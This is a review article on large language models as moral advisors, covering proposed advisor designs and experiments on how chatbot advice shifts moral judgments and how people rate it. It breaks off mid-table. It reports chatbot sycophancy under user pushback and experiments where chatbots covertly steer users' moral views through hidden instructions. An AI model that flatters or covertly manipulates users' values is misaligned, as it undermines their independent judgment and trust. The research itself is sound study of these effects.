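# Large language models as moral advisors: evidence on their influence and perceived expertise

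## What a moral advisor is, and what was hoped of an artificial one

A moral advisor is anyone people consult about what they ought to do, such as a friend, a priest, a newspaper columnist or a hospital ethicist. An artificial moral advisor is an AI system meant to help people make better moral judgments or act more morally. Philosophers described such systems years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce fluent answers to almost any request. Their makers built them for general use, but people also ask them moral questions, and psychologists have begun to measure how the answers affect the people who read them.

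### One question and four things to measure

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked participants in the UK about a woman who agrees to sell a laptop to her uncle for $200, then discovers that it would fetch $300 online. The dilemma came with four sentences of advice by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had written a version for each side. The version for keeping the promise appeals to trust and integrity, and predicts that the uncle's gratitude will bring more joy than the money could. The version for selling online calls the sale "a fair market opportunity", lists things an extra $100 could pay for, and assures the seller that her uncle will probably understand. Participants answered on a slider from −50 (take the money) to 50 (keep the promise).

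*Influence* is the change in a person's moral judgment that the advice causes, whether or not the advice is good. If the seller would have put the slider at 30 without advice, but puts it at 10 after reading the case for the online sale, the influence is 20 points. *Perceived moral expertise* is how moral, trustworthy, thoughtful or correct she rates the advice. The Moral Turing Tests, in which judges compare a machine's moral discourse with a human's, measure this. *Actual expertise* is how good the advice is. Judging that requires a standard independent of her ratings, and people dispute the standards in ethics. *Deference* is adopting a judgment because the advisor recommends it, whatever she thinks of the reasons.

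Any of these can occur without the others. A seller who already meant to keep her promise may find the altruistic advice wise without changing her judgment, so the perceived expertise is high and the influence is zero. A seller who thinks chatbots are ridiculous may still find the thought of the extra $100 compelling and change her judgment a lot, without deferring to anyone. A seller may also find sound advice preachy, in which case its soundness improves neither her rating of the advice nor her judgment.

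Deference is harder to see from outside, partly because people can defer to an advisor they don't think highly of. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, suspect that advice offers people an easy way to escape from a dilemma. Someone who mainly wants to be done with the question might accept a chatbot's answer much as she would accept a coin toss. Deference can also leave the verdict unchanged. A seller who was going to keep her promise out of loyalty, and now keeps it because the chatbot said to, has a different reason but would give the same rating.

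Landes and colleagues gave participants advice written entirely by GPT-4o. They told some participants that it came from ChatGPT-4o and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label had no detectable effect on their judgments.

Deference also comes in degrees. In an example from the same paper, a friend talks someone out of buying a downhill mountain bike by pointing out that her commute is five flat, paved miles. The buyer may change her mind partly because she sees the point and partly because she trusts the friend. Deference is sensible in many areas. Most people who believe there are more than four phases of matter, for example, have taken a physicist's word for it. Many philosophers think morality is different, because accepting a moral view on someone else's word does not give a person an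 understanding of it.

### Three designs

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, started from the limits of human psychology. They proposed a program that would watch for conditions that distort moral decisions, point out the user's biases, and advise her based on her own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, describes the program's four parts: a monitor that gathers morally relevant information about the surroundings, a prompter that flags morally important situations, an adviser, and an observer that tracks what the user does. The user gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list that includes legality, fairness, family, promises and net utility. The program rates how far each possible action upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 down to −1, adjusts the ratings by her weights,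 and suggests the best action.

The simplest way to combine the ratings is a weighted sum. Suppose the laptop seller gives promises a weight of 1, and family and net utility 0.5 each. Selling to the uncle might rate 1 on promises, 1 on family and −0.2 on net utility, since the higher bidder presumably wants the laptop more. The total is 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. Selling online might rate −1, −0.5 and 0.2, for a total of −1 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −1.15, so the program recommends the uncle. A seller who gave weight only to net utility would get the opposite recommendation from the same ratings. Savulescu and Maslen list sleep deprivation among the things that push people toward utilitarian choices they would not otherwise endorse, so the program might also warn the laptop seller that she had slept badly.

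All this assumes that the user's values are roughly sound, that she can report them, and that her mistakes arise in moving from those values to action. Klincewicz challenges the first assumption by imagining John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese man and does not report it. John can sincerely give fairness and benevolence the maximum weight and still ignore the advice to report, because he does not think Chinese people count in the same way. The observer has a further problem because it adjusts the weights to fit what the user does. If a seller kept breaking promises, the program would gradually lower the weight it gives to keeping them.

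Klincewicz preferred a program that argues with its user from ethical theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. People trust automated technology, sometimes more than they should, and he saw this as an advantage because it might let a machine persuade those whom other people could not. This comes close to recommending that users defer to the machine, at least at first.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, based their model on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". Firth analyzed moral statements in terms of how this observer would react to them. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no personal stake, feels no distorting passion and judges consistently. No human fits the description, but Giubilini and Savulescu thought software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, which is absolute, their advisor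 applies its user's principles, so its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Their modest opening examples are a person who cares about the environment but does not know which bin will get her paper cup recycled, and a shopper who cares about animals but cannot tell from the carton which eggs are really free-range.

In this design, the machine gathers the facts and does the calculations. It can also question a user who has no worked-out moral theory, infer rules from her answers, and show her a ranking of options instead of a single one. The user chooses the principles or picks a ready-made version, such as a Catholic one programmed by Catholic experts, and can reject the advice. Because such an advisor would help a psychopath as readily as a good person, Giubilini and Savulescu added "moral filters", basic constraints from a panel of experts that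 would, for example, keep the program from advising anyone to kill or steal.

They also answered the worry that some of the advice would seem absurd. A user who professes utilitarianism may be told that she ought to give away half her income. She can then revise her judgment and give more, take a milder version of the advice and give a third, or conclude that she is not a utilitarian. Philosophers call the result of adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other *reflective equilibrium*. The process starts only if the user notices that the advice seems wrong to her and stops to think, so someone who simply complies gets none of the benefit.

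A third design, from 2020, is a Socratic assistant that gives no verdicts. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, describe the process as one of reflective dialogue, critical questioning and reasoned deliberation. The user first gives her own solution. The program then checks whether the facts are right, whether a key word has more than one meaning, whether the conclusion follows and fits her other judgments, and whether she is too tired to be deciding now. The laptop seller might have to say why $100 justifies breaking her word, and whether she would accept the same reasoning from an uncle who had found a cheaper laptop elsewhere. She makes the final decision, and the program can then help her carry it out.

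Proponents of this design objected that the two earlier ones leave the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, the machine works out a recommendation and she accepts or declines it. If the machine broke down, she would decide about as badly as before, and nothing in the process would have led her to question her values. In their own design, the program must find flaws in arguments without favoring any ethical theory, and the user must tolerate being questioned and be willing to change her mind. They expected people to trust such a program more than a human questioner because it would lack familiar human weaknesses.

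### The argument the designs share

None of the three proposals sets out its case in quite this form, but they all lean on the same premises:

1. The advisor is consistent and impartial.
2. Users can tell good advice from bad.
3. Users take the advice up by their own reasoning.

If all three premises hold, an artificial advisor improves people's moral judgments while leaving those judgments their own. Liew and colleagues report the premise about the machine as a common theoretical claim that an advisor without emotions, prejudices or limits on processing information should give more consistent, impartial and rational guidance than a human can. The Socratic assistant needs consistency less than the others do, since it issues no verdicts, but it depends heavily on impartiality because its choice of questions can steer a person as well as an answer can.

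Every design leaves the final decision to the user, which protects her only if she can tell good advice from bad. How much her own reasoning matters depends on what one wants from the machine. Someone who cares only about outcomes could drop the premise about her reasoning and tell people to obey a reliable advisor, and Landes and colleagues note that parts of the literature lean that way. The Socratic assistant, however, is meant above all to engage the user's own reasoning. All three premises are claims about how machines and people behave, so experiments can provide evidence about them.

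### The advisors people got

General chatbots follow none of these designs. The seller can ask ChatGPT about the laptop without first filling in a table of weights, and she gets an answer, usually with reasons. She could tell the chatbot to apply her principles, or to only question her, but she doesn't have to. Its default outlook comes from the company that trained it. Anthropic writes in the constitution for its chatbot Claude that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". That describes a character with its own ethics, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu wanted a tool that applies the user's.

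Chatbots also do not reliably hold a position when users object, which leaves them some way from Firth's observer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found it in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they did not. Anthropic reports that its next models did better.

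Chatbots have probably become advisors more because they are easy to access than because of how they were designed. They are available at any hour and will answer nearly anything, and some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily.

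It is much less clear how many of them want moral advice. Anthropic's study comes closest to an answer. It started with a million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6 percent of those sought personal guidance, defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76 percent of the guidance conversations. Ethics was one of five smaller categories, and Anthropic gives no figure for it. The smallest of the top four accounted for 11 percent, so ethics made up at most 11 percent of the guidance conversations and under 0.7 percent of the 639,000.

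That figure surely understates how often people ask moral questions, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic and would probably have filed the laptop question under finance or relationships. Claude's users are also not a representative population.

Other sources use different categories. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, from a time when the product had 700 million weekly users. According to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, "practical guidance" made up 28.3 percent of chats, but that includes help with schoolwork and workout tips. Relationships, feelings and personal reflections made up 1.9 percent. Surveys count people instead of conversations and give higher numbers. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten used chatbots for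 emotional support. Newsday reports a poll by Elon University and *The Washington Post* in which 27 percent of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, a category broad enough to include entertainment. Moral advice seems to be a small part of what chatbots do, but at this scale it still accounts for a great many conversations.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes a few of those conversations in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating, careers and substance use, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. The AI told users what they "should" and "must" do. Users asked "am I doing the right thing", replied "you're right", and often adopted the AI's standards without independent moral reasoning.

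### The trolley dilemmas

Much of the research on moral judgment uses starker cases than the laptop case. In the *switch dilemma*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it so that it kills one person instead. In the *bridge dilemma*, the only way to save the five is to push one person in front of the trolley. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, would sacrifice the one person in both cases because one death is better than five. A Kantian would refuse to push. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes the relevant principle as treating people as ends in themselves and never as tools, and pushing someone would use them as a tool to stop the trolley. The switch is less clear-cut for a Kantian. Diverting the trolley does not use the one person in that way, since it would save the five even if the other track were empty,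 but a strict rule against killing would still forbid it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl used these dilemmas in their 2023 experiment on ChatGPT's advice. Landes and colleagues prefer cases like the laptop one. They argue that hardly anyone has to decide whether to sacrifice a stranger, and that people are far more likely to ask a chatbot about family obligations or about putting themselves first.

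## How far a chatbot's advice changes moral judgments

On December 14, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they then tested how these answers affected people who had to make the same judgment.

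### The experiment of December 2022

The researchers kept three answers on each side. A week later, they ran an online experiment in which each participant read either the switch or the bridge dilemma, saw one of the answers, and judged whether the sacrifice was right. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, an AI-powered chatbot. They told the others that it came from "a moral advisor" and removed every mention of ChatGPT from the text. The two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two source labels and three versions of each answer made 24 conditions.

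The researchers randomly assigned 1,851 US residents to these conditions but analyzed only the 767 (41 percent) who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was.

The advice had a clear effect in both dilemmas. Among participants who knew it came from ChatGPT, judgments differed between those who read the case for the sacrifice and those who read the case against it (*z* = 5.37 in the bridge dilemma and 3.76 in the switch dilemma; values beyond about 2 are statistically significant). In the bridge dilemma, most people approved of pushing the stranger after reading the case for it, and most disapproved after reading the case against it.

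Krügel and colleagues describe the advice as having almost the same effect whether it was labeled as coming from a chatbot or a human. That is fair for the switch dilemma, where the test for a difference gave *p* = 0.622. In the bridge dilemma, the advice had a larger effect under the human label, and the test gave *p* = 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Readers may well have discounted the chatbot's advice a little in that dilemma, but they did not ignore it.

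Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. The researchers used participants' replies to reconstruct the judgments people believed they would have made on their own. These judgments still leaned toward whichever advice people had read, in both dilemmas and under both labels (*p* < 0.01 each time), although random assignment of the advice should have made them about the same in every group. Only 67 percent thought the other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

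### Does the advice corrupt judgment?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) wrote in their preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT "threatens to corrupt" its users' moral judgment. The abstract of the published paper concludes that it "corrupts rather than improves" that judgment. The experiment does not provide enough support for the stronger wording.

The experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice. Suppose that one of the two verdicts is correct, that good advice raises the share of people who reach it by *u* points, and that bad advice lowers the share by *d* points. The experiment measured the difference between the two advised groups, which is *u* + *d*. If half of users get each kind of advice, the average change in correct judgments is (*u* − *d*)/2, which could be positive, negative or zero. The researchers created the even split by keeping three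 answers on each side, and they did not report how often ChatGPT gave each verdict.

Random assignment to contradictory advice is enough to show that the advice influenced people's judgments, even without a group that received no advice. The finding that people underestimate this influence doesn't depend on such a group either. The claim that the advice "corrupts" judgment also holds in one sense, because a person whose verdict depends on which of two contradictory answers she happened to get has reached it badly, even if it is right.

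The exclusions are a more difficult problem. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropping people for what they say after reading the advice can undo that. For example, a participant who finds pushing the stranger monstrous might skim the case for pushing and later misremember it as a case against. Excluding her would make the remaining readers of that advice look more persuaded than the full group was. The bias could also run the other way. The researchers registered the exclusion rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result, but that does not make the remaining groups comparable. The effect on attentive readers is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the paper's main text gives no results for all 1,851 participants.

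Finally, few people ever face a runaway trolley, and they may be easier to persuade about a case they have never had to think about. The experiment shows that a short text can change a moral judgment, including one as emotionally charged as whether to push a man off a bridge. But it provides little evidence of how much the same text would change a view someone has lived by for years.

### How consistent later models are

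Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, measured how often two of OpenAI's 2024 models gave conflicting answers to the same moral dilemma. They sent each dilemma 1,000 times to GPT-4o and 1,000 times to o1-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering. The wording was the same each time and asked for a yes or no answer. "Other" in the table covers answers that avoided a verdict, for example by discussing how hard the choice is.

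| Dilemma and model | Yes, sacrifice one | No | Other | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Bridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Bridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o's answer on the switch dilemma is yes with probability 0.415 and no with probability 0.307, so two people who each ask it have about a 25 percent chance (2 × 0.415 × 0.307) of getting opposite verdicts. Among pairs in which both get a clear verdict, 49 percent get opposite ones, about what two coin tosses would give. With o1-mini, the chance of opposite verdicts is zero on the switch dilemma and about 16 percent on the bridge dilemma.

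Consistent advice can be risky too, because it can shift the views of a whole population. Suppose advice moves 10 in every 100 readers toward whatever it recommends, and 1,000 people consult an advisor. If the advisor says yes half the time and no half the time, chance determines which way each user is pushed. About 50 people move each way, and the group's overall opinion stays the same. If the advisor always says yes, all 100 move toward yes, and nobody can discover the problem by asking again. Pfeffer and colleagues worry about this population-wide shift because o1-mini leaned toward the utilitarian answer in both dilemmas. However, they tested only one prompt per dilemma and one company's models, so they present this as a reason for more research.

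Models can also respond consistently to the form of a question instead of its substance. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. People tend to prefer inaction to action in moral dilemmas, a tendency known as omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly. A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias people did not have, so rephrasing a question could change the decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

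These biases vary widely in size between models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend is deciding whether to kill an injured deer to end its suffering. The friend will do it only if told to in the first version, and will do it unless stopped in the second. A model that answers "no" to intervening in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second. Across eight models, the rate of these double refusals ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B, with GPT-4o-mini at 45 percent.

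These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The researchers had selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, and the average rate fell from about 30 percent to 17 percent when they sampled from all the scenarios. Inaction was also always the "no" answer, so a model that favors "no" would look as if it favored inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash said "yes" to both versions 23 percent of the time.

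Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these effects in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. All 23 configurations showed some bias from the form of the answer. The most biased was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off, which mostly answered "no" both when asked if it approved of an action and when asked if it opposed it (although this estimate is based on fewer usable answers than planned). Reasoning reduced the larger biases but did not remove them all. But when models could state a decision in their own words, their verdicts agreed well with a separate set of graded ratings (median correlation 0.87).

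People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get an answer in free text, so a bias toward the word "no" is a bigger problem for researchers who require one-word answers, as Pfeffer and colleagues did, than for a typical user.

Advice can also be inconsistent when models answer in free text. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each conversation included one reason for an action and one reason against it, and the models answered freely. Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages, rather than giving both in one, reversed it in 10 to 24 percent.

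The models gave more weight to whichever reason came last, but the order effect was statistically significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. A model might tell the laptop seller from the earlier example to keep her promise if she mentions her uncle's trust last, but to sell online if she mentions the $100 last. The models ignored remarks about the weather and mostly changed their verdicts when given relevant new facts. The user's stated opinion had a smaller effect. It shifted the verdicts of the GPT and Gemini models by 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale on average and had no significant effect on Claude's.

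### Judgments that moved and judgments that did not

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added the missing comparison with people who got no advice. In January 2024, 111 people in Japan judged both trolley dilemmas without advice, and 50.5 percent approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 22.5 percent in the bridge case. The next month, another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four decisions and were told it came from either ChatGPT or a human expert. GPT-4 had written arguments for both sides, and Ikeda chose versions that students had rated about equally persuasive.

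In the switch dilemma, advice moved judgments in both directions. In the bridge dilemma it had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.306), whereas in the American experiment it had reversed the majority judgment. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not affect judgments driven by negative emotion, or that Japanese participants may have been particularly resistant to this kind of persuasion. Ikeda also analyzed all participants, whereas Krügel and colleagues analyzed only those who remembered the advice. Inattention can't fully explain the lack of a detectable effect, however, because participants in the switch dilemma weren't filtered either and did respond to advice.

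The other two decisions gave mixed results as well:

- **Money now or later.** Participants chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. Advice moved their choices except when ChatGPT recommended taking the smaller sum now.
- **Choice of surgeon.** Participants chose between a man with 20 years' experience and a woman with 30. Advice to choose the man made more people do so, while advice to choose the woman changed little. Ikeda attributes this to the stubbornness of stereotypes, but only 21.6 percent of people without advice had chosen the man, so there was not much room for improvement.

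The group without advice came from a separate, earlier survey, which makes comparisons with it weaker than comparisons between people who got opposite advice.

A more recent Japanese experiment makes it look less likely that people generally resist advice about the bridge dilemma. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 130 people judge both dilemmas and then read a ChatGPT argument against their own verdict. About 32 percent changed sides on the switch and 37 percent on the bridge. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without a counterargument, so some of these people might have changed sides anyway, and no group that read a counterargument from a human. A move from 3 to 4 on the six-point scale also counted as changing sides. Even so, an argument against the position a person has just taken seems able to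 change their judgment where general advice may fail.

Trust in AI did not predict who changed their minds in either Japanese study. Ikeda found more change among people who habitually second-guess their decisions, and Tamura and colleagues found more among people who were less confident at the start.

### Chatbots with instructions to steer

The answers from December 2022 were ChatGPT's replies to a plain question, although the researchers chose which ones to show. Ikeda and Tamura and colleagues asked for arguments for particular sides. In two experiments from 2026, researchers gave a chatbot standing instructions to push people in a particular direction during live conversations. These two experiments are evidence of what a company or a malicious operator could do, not of what an ordinary chatbot does by default.

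In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from utilitarian principles and one that argued from deontological principles, which treat certain acts as wrong whatever their results. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the chatbots, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

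The researchers scored utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a greater benefit. In the other ten it does not, so the act is wrong under both utilitarianism and deontology. The standard method defines a person's utilitarian score, *U*, as the share of harmful acts she rejects in the second set minus the share she rejects in the first. Her deontological score is the share she rejects in the first set divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects four of ten acts in the first set and nine of ten in the second has *U* = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

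Each chatbot raised its users' score for the matching moral theory and left their score for the other about the same. On a standardized scale, the deontological chatbot raised its users' average from −0.23 to 0.60, and it was 0.37 two weeks later. The utilitarian chatbot raised its users' average from −0.24 to 0.60, and it was 0.44 two weeks later. Roughly 70 to 80 percent of the change therefore remained in both groups. However, people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may partly have remembered the conclusions they had reached in conversation. If so, the results would show a lasting influence on those 20 judgments but not a broader change in moral outlook.

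The second study looked for wider effects among 274 American participants, some of whom judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Both chatbots again shifted people toward their own principles. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies they had not discussed, on subjects from abortion to compulsory vaccination. A statistical analysis linked the deontological chatbot to less willingness to vote for all 11, through its users' higher deontological scores. It found no such link for the utilitarian chatbot. Lyu and colleagues think a stronger aversion to doing wrong makes people wary of new policies in general. The evidence on policies is weaker than the evidence on the dilemmas, because the researchers randomized only the chatbots and the analysis assumes that the scores caused the policy views.

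In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary wrongs, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight such cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each case, they talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model, then rated the case again. For four of the cases, the chatbot had hidden instructions to try to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

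High ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later, when 47 people responded. Low ratings, which only 26 of those people had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The average for the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation, but this is less direct evidence than asking them.

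*Regression to the mean* could explain the changes in ratings without any persuasion. Any rating depends partly on chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading, so people who give an unusually high rating once will tend to give a lower one next time, and those who give an unusually low rating will tend to give a higher one. This would move ratings in the same directions the chatbot was pushing. The flat average in the neutral condition does not rule it out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise would cancel out.

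To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the neutral cases into those that people had first rated above 5 and those below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did, so the immediate effect looks real. The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. By the two-week follow-up, the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen significantly, as regression would predict, while those the chatbot had already lowered did not change. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it could equally mean that the neutral ratings had caught up. For low ratings, the equivalent comparison was not significant (*p* = 0.120).

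Their analysis of regression to the mean does not compare cases the chatbot argued about with cases that had similar initial ratings but that it did not argue about. That comparison would test whether the chatbot's arguments changed ratings more between the first session and the follow-up. For now, Lyu and colleagues offer better evidence that a chatbot's influence can last two weeks, because they assigned the direction of persuasion at random instead of basing it on people's first answers.

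## How people rate a chatbot's moral advice against a human's

Most researchers who study what people think of a chatbot's moral advice have used some version of a test that the philosophers Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000, when no machine could seriously attempt it.

### Two Moral Turing Tests

In Alan Turing's original test, judges question a human and a computer, and the computer passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. The *Moral Turing Test* limits the conversation to morality. A flaw in this version is that a machine fails if its answers always seem wiser than the human's, because judges can then tell which one is the machine.

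Allen and colleagues therefore proposed a *Comparative Moral Turing Test*, in which judges say whether a human's or a machine's answers are more moral, without having to identify who wrote which. The machine passes if the judges rate its answers at least as highly as the human's.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that moral Turing tests measure conversation, whereas morality is mainly about actions. That is a good reason not to call a machine a moral agent just because it passes one. For an advisor, whose job is to talk, the objection matters less than whether the judges can recognize good advice.

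### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran modified versions of both tests. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Raters chose the best student answer for each act, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

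A representative sample of US adults then compared the two answers in each pair in ten ways, such as which one they agreed with more and which writer seemed more virtuous. The researchers did not mention computers at this stage, and only 7 of the 286 people included in the analysis guessed that one was involved.

For each quality, a pair counts as −1 if the participant prefers GPT-4's answer, 1 if they prefer the human's and 0 if they have no preference, so ten pairs give a score between −10 and 10. The median score for agreement was −2, which a participant could get by preferring GPT-4 in five pairs, the human in three and neither in two. GPT-4's biggest lead was on intelligence, with a median of −3. It also led on rationality (−2) and on trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being a better person (−1 each). On compassion, the median was 0 and the test found no difference.

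Averaged over all ten qualities, the median rating was −1.4. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect size (*r* = −0.64), which they calculated by dividing the test statistic (−10.88) by the square root of the number of participants (286). This measures how consistently people leaned toward the computer, not how far. If every participant had scored −0.1, the smallest possible lean, *r* would have been −1. Most people preferred GPT-4's answers overall, but typically by a modest margin.

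GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the second test, in which the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80.1 percent of participants identified the chatbot's answer in more than half of the pairs.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they seemed better than the students'. Participants favored GPT-4 more strongly on moral wrongs, such as the robbery, than on breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. But they were slightly better at identifying its answers on breaches of convention, which doesn't fit this explanation well. When asked what differences they had noticed, about 70 percent of participants selected word choice, and the same share selected length. GPT-4's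 answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.

A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had raised this possibility and pointed out that style and content are hard to separate. For example, GPT-4 called the robbery "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy", while the student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man". GPT-4's wording sounds more educated, but it also mentions a right that the student's leaves out, so a reader who prefers it may be responding to the style or the content.

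### Chatbots against The Ethicist

People don't need advice on whether armed robbery is wrong, and students in an introductory course set a fairly low standard for comparison. Danica Dillion, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and her colleagues (2025) used a much higher standard.

Dillion and colleagues first asked 501 US adults to rate moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by a sample of Americans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. The researchers then compared GPT-4o with *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas. GPT-4o's advice scored higher on every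 measure except nuance, where the difference was not significant.

In both studies, the models also passed the comparative test even though participants often recognized the AI's text. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which may explain part of its advantage.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about at length. He sees no reason to trust the average crowd worker's judgment over Appiah's.

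Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed this objection by recruiting better-qualified judges. Their 2023 pilot study included 100 laypeople, 69 MBA students and 18 ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). The judges saw advice by Appiah and GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas from the column, without being told who had written it. The researchers had given GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its advice would sound like his.

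Some judges rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's advice scored an average of 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other judges saw both pieces and chose the more useful one. Laypeople chose GPT-4's advice 59.6 percent of the time, experts 55.5 percent and MBA students 51.3 percent. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant.

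The result for experts is uncertain because only 11 of them made these choices. The confidence interval for their probability of choosing GPT-4 runs from roughly one in three to three in four, so experts could clearly prefer either Appiah's advice or GPT-4's. The pilot found no evidence that experts prefer Appiah's advice, but it was too small to show that they consider the two equally good.

Meincke and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o's training data covers at least part of the period when the columns used by Dillion and colleagues were published, so Appiah's answers may have influenced the advice that beat his. The pilot avoided this problem by using only columns published after its GPT-4 model was released in March 2023. GPT-4's lead over Appiah in the pilot was small at best, which would make sense if style or familiarity with the columns had helped GPT-4o. But the two studies also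 used different models and questions, so comparing them can't establish whether either factor helped.

### When people know the source

The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues had 642 participants, each of whom considered five of the same dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What the researchers asked | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
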